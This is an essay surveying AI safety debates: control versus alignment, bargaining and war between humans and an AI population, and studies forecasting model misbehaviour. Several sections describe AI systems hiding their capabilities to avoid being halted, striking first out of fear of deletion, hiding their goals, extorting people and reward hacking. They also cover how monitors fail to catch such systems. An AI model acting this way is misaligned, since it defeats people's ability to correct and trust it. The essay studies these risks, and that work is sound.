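People might be safe with AI without being in charge of it, as Yampolskiy's baby is safe with its parents. An AI system that reliably pursued what the people it affects want would need much less restraint. People who hope for this have different relationships between people and AI in mind, and the differences show up when a person and a machine disagree, such as when an old man decides to stop taking his heart pills, against the advice of the machine that looks after him.

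- The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, and so to defer to them. Such a machine would argue with the old man and then accept his decision, because his refusal is evidence about what he wants.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares the relationship he hopes for to a mother's with her baby. The mother is far more capable, but she cares about the baby and its crying moves her to act. A motherly machine would certainly listen to the old man, but it might not let him refuse.
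- Under delegated control, as with the car that drives its passenger to the gym without being asked, the machine acts on its own estimate of what is good for him. It might dissolve the pills in his soup.

The old man stays in control with Russell's machine. With the others he may live longer, but he can't rely on getting his way. Chin and colleagues think that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But they also say that being in control requires the ability to keep setting and resetting goals. If a machine learned what people wanted in one decade and pursued it forever, they would no longer be in control once they changed their minds. Chin and colleagues cite Bales (2024), who calls it disenfranchisement when AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. The people in Yampolskiy's human zoo would be an example.

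Relying on alignment alone would require people to get it right without a chance to correct their mistakes. Operators who can stop and retrain a system can start using it when they are fairly sure that its goals are good, then fix any errors they find. Without that ability, an error in its goals may be permanent, so they need to be much surer beforehand. Russell's design reduces this problem, since a machine that really defers to people can be a little wrong about other things. But its makers would still have to verify that it really defers, and that it would keep deferring once it was powerful enough to refuse.

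Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that an AI system is safe, because a system waiting for a chance to do harm would also pass. Yampolskiy quotes a principle, named after Vinge, that an agent's designer has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. The designers would have to understand how the system chooses well enough to trust choices they couldn't foresee, as Deep Blue's programmers did with its chess moves.

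People trust mothers partly because there have been so many of them, and when a mother neglects or hurts her children, relatives, neighbours or a court may step in. The first AI system to look after humanity would have no such track record, and there might be nobody able to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a well-meaning model often lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and that giving it enough personal information to judge would create new risks of theft.

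Alignment without control is therefore possible in principle, but developers would have to do more to achieve it than to achieve alignment with control. Anyone who proposes it because control is too hard has to explain why verifying a system's goals in advance would be easier.

### The dangers of being in control

The arguments so far assume that control is good, but Nyholm (2022), as Chin and colleagues describe his view, denies that it always is. Self-control is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery. He also points out that control can be direct or indirect, and more or less robust. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be wrong. This objection is strongest if AI systems can be wronged, now or in the future.

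Vacek (2023) replied that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. This seems a reasonable compromise even if some AI systems turn out to matter morally, because having the power to stop someone doesn't require owning them, just as the police can stop a dangerous driver without owning him.

A more immediate worry is who would control the AI, and solving the technical problem of control could make this danger worse. An AI that does whatever its owner says is no protection against a cruel owner. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but a dictator with enough obedient machines might not need them.

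Narayanan and Kapoor argue that protecting people from superintelligence and protecting them from one another call for opposite policies. Governments would have to concentrate power and control AI centrally to contain a superintelligence, but they should spread power out to guard against terrorists, profiteers and would-be autocrats, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. If some of that AI were uncontrollable, spreading it would be a disaster. They don't think a compromise would work, although they note that some measures, such as making AI companies more transparent, help either way. In their 2026 essay, they warn that seriously trying to stop powerful AI from spreading would require licences and restrictions on models that anyone can download, and could end with governments deciding what AI research people may share.

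But people are no safer from a dictator when the dictator's AI systems escape control. Yampolskiy is right that malicious people can't fully exploit an uncontrollable AI, but they could still do a great deal of damage with one that obeyed them most of the time. The danger of concentrated control is a good reason to divide control among many people and make them answerable to others, but it doesn't justify giving up control of AI.

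In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assume that AI really could destroy humanity, and argue that attempts to control it that only partly succeed may then be harmful. Suppose that a disaster, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is bound to happen sooner or later, and that AI keeps getting more powerful, so a later disaster would be worse. A precaution that merely postpones the disaster then makes it bigger. They compare this to giving chalk to a mountaineer who can't possibly reach the top, since a better grip only means a longer fall.

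In a hypothetical case where the potential damage doubles every year, a precaution that delays the disaster from year two to year five makes it eight times as damaging. Precautions that make the date less certain can also do harm, even if the average date stays the same. If a disaster in year zero would do 1 unit of damage, one in year five would do 32. An even chance of a disaster in year two or year eight has the same average date, but the average damage is 130 units, because the early disaster would do 4 units and the late one 256.

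The argument's weak point is its assumption that disaster is certain. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing damage takes precision that causing it does not. But fallible safeguards can improve, and the total risk stays small if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues call the belief that safety could outpace danger in this way "Optimistic Optimism". They think this is unlikely to happen, but that is a forecast about AI rather than a matter of logic.

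Their argument also considers only the size of the first disaster, which they acknowledge can be misleading. If larger disasters will happen regardless, preventing a small one now is still worthwhile. They don't object to ordinary measures that limit damage, unless these encourage faster development, and they accept that a device that both prevents falls and softens them could be a great idea.

The argument doesn't apply to a precaution that stops AI from becoming more powerful, because a later disaster would then be no worse than an early one. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from the argument. It applies much better to precautions that hide faults. If a developer trains away the visible signs of a problem but leaves the cause, the system will pass its tests, people will give it more important work, and the problem will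 reappear when more depends on the system. Small public failures, by contrast, can be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the incidents of summer 2026 brought warnings about AI to a wider public, along with calls to slow its development.

### What both camps accept and where they part

Neither side expects people to predict every action of a system more capable than they are, and neither should object to that unpredictability in a system that can do no damage. Yampolskiy thinks people can control some narrow systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising and accept that the control of AI agents needs more research. Both sides want stronger safeguards than OpenAI had in July 2026.

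The disagreement is about whether people can stop a very capable AI system from gaining power. If they can, its mistakes should stay small enough to correct, and uncertainty about its goals matters less. If they can't, the outcome depends on those goals, and people would have to verify them before giving up the chance to change them.

They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Yampolskiy fears a failure that nobody can undo, so he thinks nobody should build a general superintelligence without proof that people can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences and investigate the risk. They think strict limits on AI would concentrate power and would fail anyway once the technology became cheap. They fear that a few people would keep that power, even though the failure the limits were meant to prevent might never have happened.

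## Whether isolation between humans and an AI population would be peace

People who doubt that anyone can control a very capable AI may still hope for isolation, in which humans and AI have few or no dealings with each other. An AI population might keep to itself, with its own data centres and power stations, and ask people for nothing. Or people might shut it out by cutting it off from their networks, banning its use or refusing to deal with it.

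Humans and an AI population could be isolated from each other without being at peace. Two countries with a closed border and no trade may each be planning to invade the other. They are at peace only if neither expects to gain by attacking or dispossessing the other, and each has reason to believe that the other expects no such gain. So isolation, whichever side chooses it, does not by itself make an AI population safe or settle its conflict with humans.

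Suppose that two villages on the same river stop speaking to each other. Their quarrel may look finished, but several things could restart it:

- Both villages still need the water.
- The upper village may be building a dam where the lower village can't see it.
- The lower village can't find out what the dam is for, because nobody will answer its questions or let it look.
- Neither village buys anything from the other, so neither would lose a customer by attacking.

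Living apart would leave humans and an AI population with the same sources of conflict. Data centres use land, electricity and water that people also need. The AI systems might become much more capable without anyone testing them or knowing what they intended. If the two populations didn't trade, the AI systems would also have no trade to lose by attacking people.

A ban that stopped anyone from building such systems, as Yampolskiy wants, would prevent this conflict because there would be no AI population. But if the ban came too late or some developers ignored it, people would face AI systems they knew even less about.

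### Why two sides fight when both would rather settle

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries go to war when war destroys things that both sides want. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), applies Fearon's answer to AI systems about as powerful as humanity whose goals conflict with human goals.

Suppose humans and an AI population are competing for a stock of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the stock. Each side can then expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the stock by fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4, such as half each, is better for both than war.

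Disagreement about who would win can stop the two sides from reaching an agreement. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of victory, each expects to get 0.56 of the whole from fighting. No division can satisfy both, because two shares of 0.56 add up to more than the whole.

Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems are especially likely to misjudge their chances of winning a war against each other. Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. There have been no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and weapons that work on one side, such as germs, may do nothing to the other. Some people will also assume that AI can never be more than a docile servant, and so be certain that humans would win. Both sides may also bluff, which works better when nobody can check their claims.

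Isolation would make it harder to know what AI systems can do. Developers who test and use the systems every day have at least some evidence, but people who had avoided an AI population for ten years would be guessing.

The other main obstacle is a commitment problem, which arises when a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Suppose humans have a 90 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 percent chance next year. The winner of a war this year would control what was left of the stock in both years, so fighting now is worth 0.72 a year to the humans, or 1.44 in total.

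The AI population could offer the humans the entire stock this year to keep the peace. But next year it will expect 0.72 from a war, so it will leave the humans at most 0.28. That gives them at most 1.28 over the two years, which is less than they can expect from attacking at once. A promise of 0.75 each year would suit both sides. The humans would get 1.5 in total, and the AI population would get 0.5, more than the 0.16 it can expect from a war now. But nothing would make the AI population keep this promise once it was stronger.

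Goldstein expects AI systems to grow more powerful, partly because developers keep training them with more data and computing power, and partly because they increasingly help to improve AI. He also cites Fearon's later argument that rational parties may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous.

Isolation would not stop the AI population's growth, and the terms of isolation could speed it up. If people gave an AI population land and power stations on condition that it left them alone, they would be helping it expand further. Goldstein makes a similar point about bargains over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off switch, where any concession changes who would win a later war.

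Goldstein suggests that giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, could help limit a war with humans. Wars are easier to limit when both sides recognise a dividing line, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so a separate territory would give both sides a border to respect. But he wants this alongside trade and better measurement of what AI systems can do, so the two sides would not be isolated from each other.

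Goldstein's analysis doesn't cover AI systems that are vastly more powerful than people. Such systems would lose almost nothing in a war, so they would have little reason to bargain. He compares such a war to a human stepping on an anthill.

### What shutting AI out might provoke

Much of the work on AI risk concerns systems that pursue an assigned goal in a disastrous way their makers didn't expect. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that this work neglects the danger that an AI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If each side could destroy the other, the result could be all-out war. Totschnig concludes that trying to control such an AI might cause the catastrophe that control is meant to prevent.

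An AI that expects people to delete it has a reason to strike first, even if it would otherwise be harmless. Once people realise this, they have a stronger reason to delete it, which makes the AI's fear more reasonable. Isolating the AI doesn't remove either side's fear, and the AI may see it as preparation for deletion.

But this requires an AI that can strike back. A weak system on an isolated computer can't start a war, however threatened it is, and containing it may be sensible. Totschnig's argument also counts more against threatening to destroy AI systems than against restricting them. People could limit what a system can reach and still assure it that they will store it rather than delete it, though getting the system to believe them would be a problem.

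In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that existing law will "actively make things worse". According to *Beyond Control*, they model the present relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) makes a similar case against denying AI systems any legal standing. Barnett expects some AI agents to have their own goals before they are powerful enough to take over the world. If they cannot legally own property or make contracts, and their owners may alter them or shut them down at will, they have strong reason to hide those goals. People then have to keep monitoring and outwitting increasingly clever systems.

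Steven Byrnes replied that this is like handing money to burglars so they won't have to sneak around at night. Wherever the law draws the line, an AI that wants something the law forbids will look for ways to get it. If it can get more paperclips by owning property, it may be able to get even more by also secretly starting a pandemic.

Byrnes is right that people would still need to watch AI systems while doing business with them. But Barnett is right that a system with property and customers has something to lose if people catch it cheating. Refusing all dealings with AI systems removes this deterrent without reducing the need to watch them.

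### A model of humans and AI sharing the world's resources

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test the hope that humans and AI will both do well because each will need the other. The model also helps in thinking about isolation, because it separates two things that people easily confuse. The no-interaction baseline is how well off a party would be if the other did not exist, and the disagreement point is how well off it would be if the two sides failed to agree. The disagreement point can be worse because the other party still exists and can take things, as a neighbour might take half of someone's garden.

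In the model, humans are one party and the AI population is another. The AI systems' "preferences" are just a summary of what the systems reliably do, with no assumption that they have feelings or wishes.

Humans get a share *x* of one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are when humans use them. More resources always help, but each extra bit helps less. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their no-interaction baseline payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

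Now suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. Humans then need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, because 1 − e^(−4 × 0.25) is again 0.63.

The AI's output depends on how many resources it has and how much it needs people. If humans receive enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on, the AI produces its full output. Otherwise it produces a fraction *θ* of that output, which Mohseni calls the AI's independence. Independence ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it produces just as much without them.

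Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about humans at all, and that humans need a quarter of the resources to keep it fully productive. If its independence is 0.6, it can produce 60 percent of its full output alone, so human cooperation is worth up to 40 percent of the resources to it. That is more than the quarter humans need, so a deal could leave both sides better off. If its independence is 0.8, human cooperation is worth at most 20 percent, and no such deal exists. A deal that benefits both sides is possible only when independence is below 0.75. The AI's capability doesn't affect this threshold, because greater capability increases its output alone and its output with people in the same proportion.

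Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. The terms depend on each side's bargaining power and what each would have without an agreement. Suppose humans would lose half their baseline without one, leaving them with about 0.32. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, it could offer them just under a tenth of the resources, which is also worth about 0.32 to them, and they would have no better option. The AI could make this offer even if it depended on humans completely, as long as that share was enough to keep them working.

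Mohseni also solved the model at 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A good deal with an uncaring AI was possible in 62 percent of them, but humans got one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and he warns that they are not probabilities.

The worked example changes when the AI no longer needs people. Every unit of resources left to humans is then a loss to it, so an AI that doesn't care about them will leave them a quarter only if they could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. This threat weakens as the AI grows. If humans can destroy 30 units out of 100, they can protect their quarter, but once its potential output reaches 1,000, those 30 units are only 3 percent. The threat also gives the AI a reason to disarm humans.

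An AI population that can live apart from people must already be nearly independent of them, or it would break down when it left. So by the time it could choose isolation, trade would no longer protect people.

In the example, if the two sides stop dealing with each other, people end up at 0.32, below the 0.63 they had before AI. This could happen without a war, because the AI population might outbid people for electricity or build over their farmland. People would keep what they had before AI only if the AI population let them, and they can't assume that it will.

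The figure of 0.32 comes from assuming that humans lose half their baseline if there is no agreement. If they lost nothing, they would stay at 0.63 and isolation would do them no material harm. The harm from isolation therefore depends largely on whether an AI population would want what people have.

### What it takes for an independent AI to leave people enough

An independent AI that wants resources may still leave some to humans if it cares how they fare. Mohseni measures that care by the weight the AI gives the human payoff relative to its own goal, from 0 (no care) to 1 (perfect alignment).

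If the AI has all the bargaining power, it leaves humans better off than before AI only if the weight it places on their welfare exceeds *κ*/(*κ* + *u*′). Here *κ* is the AI's capability, meaning how much it can achieve towards its goal per unit of resources, and *u*′ is how much an extra unit would be worth to humans who have just enough to be as well off as before AI. In the worked example, *u*′ is about 1.47.

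| The AI's capability | Weight it must give to human welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

The exact numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so they aren't a suitable target for engineers. The upward trend matters more. The more an AI can do with a piece of land, the more it gives up by leaving that land to people, and the more it has to care about them to leave it.

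The trend depends on the AI's use for resources growing faster than people's. If humans become more productive at the same rate as the AI, they need an ever smaller share, and the required weight stops rising. In the example, if *s* rises to 100 along with the AI's capability, the weight is only about 0.73. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that growth doesn't give an uncaring AI any reason to provide them.

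The AI systems' care for people would also have to last. Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and some variants spread faster than others. Suppose one variant leaves people a quarter of its resources, another leaves them nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. The generous variant then grows more slowly unless the selfish one is penalized. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 60 percent of their resources, the average penalty is 30 percent, which is more than the 25 percent the generous systems give away, and the selfish ones die out. If the monitors catch only 40 percent, the average penalty falls to 24 percent and the selfish ones take over.

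Human monitors could not catch selfish systems in an AI population they had no contact with. The AI systems might police one another, but this works only while most of them are honest. If the generous systems in the example do the monitoring, and would catch half of the selfish ones when those are rare, the selfish ones take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population. An AI population that was content to leave people alone when it withdrew might therefore not stay that way. This assumes that variants that keep more resources spread faster. That need not be true if developers choose the variants, but human developers would not be choosing them in an isolated population.

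### Whether people should stop in time

Mohseni's model also supports a case for shutting AI out, or at least for stopping its development, while people still can. If people expect the next generation of AI to leave them worse off, and no one can bind it to do otherwise, refusing to continue may be their best choice. Refusing may still be wasteful, because both sides might have preferred to continue if the AI could have guaranteed the terms.

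Humans can stop AI development wastefully more often when the AI cares moderately about them. In one example, Mohseni tries many combinations of how independent the next AI will be and how much bargaining power it will have. If the AI doesn't care about humans at all, they stop development wastefully in 65 percent of these cases. The share rises to 86 percent when the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8, because humans already have a good deal and so have more to lose. It falls to zero only when the weight is nearly 1.

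People would also have to know when to halt or seal off an AI. If they plan to do so whenever one becomes too capable, every very capable AI has a reason to appear less capable than it is. Mohseni proves that all of them will do so if hiding is easy enough and very capable systems are not too common. This includes well-meaning systems that value being allowed to continue. A system that hides its abilities is therefore not necessarily hostile, but people would still lack the information they need to decide whether to stop it.

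### The case that separation could be enough

Barnett thinks people may become safer as they become less important. He argues that when humans have lost their influence over the economy, AI systems will find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to. He compares this to how most people relate to the world's remaining hunter-gatherers. If hunter-gatherers ran the major governments, someone who hated their policies might want to overthrow them, but today hunter-gatherers hardly ever obstruct anyone.

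Physical differences between people and AI systems might help too. AI systems don't eat or breathe, so they don't need land for farming or breathable air. A very capable AI population might prefer places that are useless to people, such as the far side of the Moon. Greater ability makes it easier for AI systems to avoid people as well as to remove them.

Distance may protect people less than they expect. Human armies usually get weaker the further they are from home, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI, which might fight through computer networks. The AI systems would also start out on Earth, where their machines are, and would need a great deal of energy and material from the planet they share with people before they could build anything on the Moon.

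Barnett considers the objection that humans might fare like wild animals, whose forests people clear without wishing them any harm. He gives three reasons to expect better:

- Unlike animals, people can negotiate, trade and make agreements.
- AI systems may adopt norms against harming weaker agents, since each of them could one day be weaker than its successors. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.
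- People may enhance their own abilities or upload their minds to computers, and so keep up with AI.

The ability to negotiate is of little use to someone with nothing to offer. A norm protecting outdated AI systems might help humans if it also covered them, but AI systems could easily tell a human from an old program. Enhancing humans might work, though it is unclear whether the result would still be isolation.

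Mohseni agrees with Barnett that humans keep their baseline if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from them. He doesn't think they will keep it if the AI has a use for what they own. He adds that if people value the ability to correct AI systems as well as their own comfort, even an AI with limited goals must care about them enough to accept correction. An AI population that had gone off on its own would presumably accept none, so people might live comfortably beside it but have lost an ability that was important to them.

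### Whether an AI could have enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider whether an AI with limited goals might take what it needed and stop. They answer "Probably not" in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Some preferences have limits. A diver who runs out of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but nobody with enough air to breathe spends their life stockpiling oxygen. Most people also have preferences they never fully satisfy, such as making the world better. An AI might have a hundred goals and be able to meet ninety-nine of them with the output of one nuclear power station, but it would still prefer to spend all the remaining resources in the universe on the last one.

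A goal that looks simple may be just as demanding. An AI that wants only to paint a particular car red could use extra energy to become more certain that the car is red, and then to build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the likely result to what has happened to chimpanzees. Hardly anyone hates chimpanzees, and many people try to protect them, but people also want land and timber. People can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up their own territory.

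This shows that an AI with even one unlimited goal would rather have more resources, but not how strongly it would prefer them. A billionaire would rather have an extra penny, but won't cross the road to pick one up. If painting the car and guarding it against nearly every danger already makes an AI 99.9999 percent satisfied, the slightest concern for people, or a small risk that they would fight back, might outweigh the remaining 0.0001 percent. The argument is strongest when an AI would lose nothing by taking people's resources and doesn't care about people at all, which may be exactly the situation of a very powerful AI whose training has gone wrong.

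Mohseni's results fit this. When he assumed that the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with its capability, people never needed the AI to be almost perfectly aligned, but in 63 percent of the combinations of assumptions they still needed it to care about them to some extent.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that could be fully satisfied might be deadly. It might want a whole solar system before it had enough, or make Earth uninhabitable while extracting the materials to get started. It might also fear that people would build a rival superintelligence.

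This last possibility is a serious problem for Barnett's comparison with hunter-gatherers. Humans who had already built one superintelligence might well be able to build another, whereas hunter-gatherers are not about to build a superpower. An AI population would then have a reason to watch or disable humans, however small their share of the economy. Humans could try to reassure it by giving up AI research, but it would want to check that they had, and checking would end the isolation.

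Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends that developers consider granting an AI's unintended preferences when doing so is safe and takes few resources, because refusing can needlessly turn a cooperative system into an opponent. This advice applies to an AI that mostly wants to help and cannot yet overpower its developers. Such an AI might want to score well so much that it does sloppy safety work, and satisfying that desire could free it to do the work properly. This falls far short of showing that a powerful AI population would take a modest share and leave.

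Separation could be enough for peace with an AI population that wanted little of what people have and had no reason to fear them. Such systems might be easier to build than ones that look after people. But developers would still have to give the systems suitable goals and verify that they had done so, so separation doesn't avoid the problem of alignment.

### Peace by agreement

If isolation is not enough, people and AI systems could try to make peace by doing business with each other. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts, hold property and sue those who wrong them. Companies already have these rights without being human. The rights would be meant to keep people safe, whether or not AI systems have any welfare to protect.

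The proposal relies on many small trades over a long time. Suppose an AI could gain 100 by cheating people, after which nobody would trade with it again. A single trade worth 5 would not keep it honest, but the prospect of earning 5 every month for several years would. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far greater than the gains from war, as they often are for countries that depend on each other economically.

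Barnett explains why rights might be more useful than promises. He asks the reader to imagine being a human made by aliens in a laboratory. The aliens say they will freeze anyone who admits to disagreeing with their plans and pay compensation later. Few people would confess on those terms, but more might if the law guaranteed both the payment and the freedom to spend it.

While people are stronger than AI systems, the systems have reason to doubt people's promises. Legal rights would not remove this difficulty completely, because people could later repeal them. A lasting agreement would also have to hold after AI systems become stronger, when people will have reason to doubt the systems' promises.

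Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people will do well. Byrnes points out that when one side is much stronger, the bargain that is rational under Fearon's theory may be extortion. An AI could demand money in return for not releasing a pandemic, and then demand more. In the worst case, it might offer people a painless death if they didn't resist, which would still be better for both sides than a war.

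Barnett replied that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He would settle for a comfortable retirement. But people benefit only if the wealth reaches them, and in Mohseni's model total wealth can grow enormously while humans end up with less than they started with, because an AI that doesn't care about them gives them only what it has to.

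Trade may also protect some people much better than others. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, a twentieth of the population controls what the AI needs, such as its computing supplies. That group stays above its baseline until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about the group at all. Everyone else already needs the AI to care about them a great deal when its independence is only 0.5, partly because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

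Salib and Goldstein recognise that their proposal may fail for the most capable AI systems. In a passage that Mohseni quotes, they write that such systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking them. If the value of the monthly trade shrinks from 5 to 0.01, the prospect of losing it will not deter anybody.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the law could hold even then, and that people might live on the income from what they own, as pensioners do. But someone would have to enforce the law against AI systems stronger than any human police force. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would have to be either another AI, which would itself have to care about people, or a constraint built into the AI systems, which is a form of alignment.

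An agreement is therefore most useful while AI systems still need people or have reason to fear a conflict with them. Mohseni recommends that people use this period to obtain commitments that bind later AI systems, because people will get worse terms as AI systems gain bargaining power. He also recommends tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much they still depend on people for labour, chips and electricity. An AI population that could supply all three for itself could live apart from people and would lose little by breaking its agreements with them.

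## How far the behaviour of current AI systems can be predicted

Verifying an AI system's goals, or knowing whether it will keep an agreement, requires predicting what it will do. Yampolskiy's proof that people cannot do this concerns a superintelligence, so it leaves open how well they can predict current systems. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and so far they are much better at predicting how often a system will misbehave than when it will.

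### How often a model will misbehave

A language model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers make the model larger and train it on more data (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, *The Hot Mess of AI*, 2026). But that curve cannot be used to predict how often the model will deceive its users.

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to forecast, before releasing a model, how often it will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They used the share of bad replies as the forecast and compared it with the share in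 real conversations after the release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, covered some of the same kinds of misbehaviour. On those, the forecasts were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the tests. The forecast rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

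However, for GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the results, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that rates of misbehaviour would not change. It beat that assumption on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though it did better on those whose rates changed most. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a model is scored during training. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

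### Consistent and erratic errors

A forecast of how often a system will fail is little help to someone about to give it one important task, because it does not show whether the system will fail at that particular task.

Suppose two AI systems each fail 20 percent of the time. The consistent one always fails the same fifth of its tasks, while the erratic one has a 20 percent chance of failing any task. After enough testing, people can identify the tasks the consistent system will fail and give those to somebody else, but they can never predict when the erratic system will fail.

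Yet the erratic system is easier to improve, and so can be easier to make safe. If people run it three times on each task and take the majority answer, the result is wrong only when at least two runs fail. If each run fails independently with probability 0.2, the chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about 10 percent. With five runs it falls to about 6 percent. Voting doesn't help the consistent system, because every run makes the same mistake.

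Running an agent several times and taking the majority result doesn't work if a single run can do permanent damage. If an agent has a 20 percent chance of deleting a customer database, running it three times raises the chance of losing the database to about 49 percent. Its operators could instead have several runs propose an action and carry out only the most common proposal. But each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, so they would have to repeat this at every step.

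Hägele and colleagues investigated which sort of error current models make. They split a model's error into bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

They then calculated variance as a share of total error. This share is 0 for the consistent system above. For the erratic system, it is 0.8 if each task has two possible answers and one measures squared error.

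Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models at least 30 times per question on tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The share of the models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Long runs were also much more erratic than short runs on the same question, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

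Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions their errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as erratic as those of smaller models, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged.

The researchers conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would reassure people who fear a scheming superintelligence, but the evidence comes from tasks with a known right answer, where the researchers think training rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the main kind of failure as models improve. For example, a robot that learned to seek out red floors would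 paint the ground red every time, so taking a majority vote over repeated attempts would not correct the error.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that is very unlikely in any one task can become likely over many tasks. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. In three million tasks, it is about 95 percent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that AI models in public use answer billions of queries a day, while a typical test contains hundreds or thousands.

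Passing such a test is weak evidence that a system has no rare failures. A system that fails on average once in every 333 tasks still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. To rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

Jones and colleagues found a way to make forecasts from fewer tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply if someone repeats it often enough, so they estimated each query's chance of producing a harmful answer. The highest chance in a collection of queries is usually greater when the collection is larger, and they found that the increase often follows a regular pattern. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by about the same factor.

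For example, suppose that this factor is one half:

| Number of queries | Negative logarithm of the highest chance | Chance that the riskiest query produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 3 |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could work out the last two rows by continuing the pattern and fix the problem before anyone came across it.

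Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make developers too confident.

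A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than having no idea whether a failure will ever happen. The method's main weakness is its assumption that people will ask the same sorts of questions once the system is in use as they did in the test, but attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test.

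*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar statistics to 7,725 queries, made by rewording each of 309 requests in 25 ways. It reports that a forecaster given 30 percent of the queries can predict the risk from the rest, which it has not seen. Since all the queries came from one collection, the result doesn't show what would happen if users started asking for something new.

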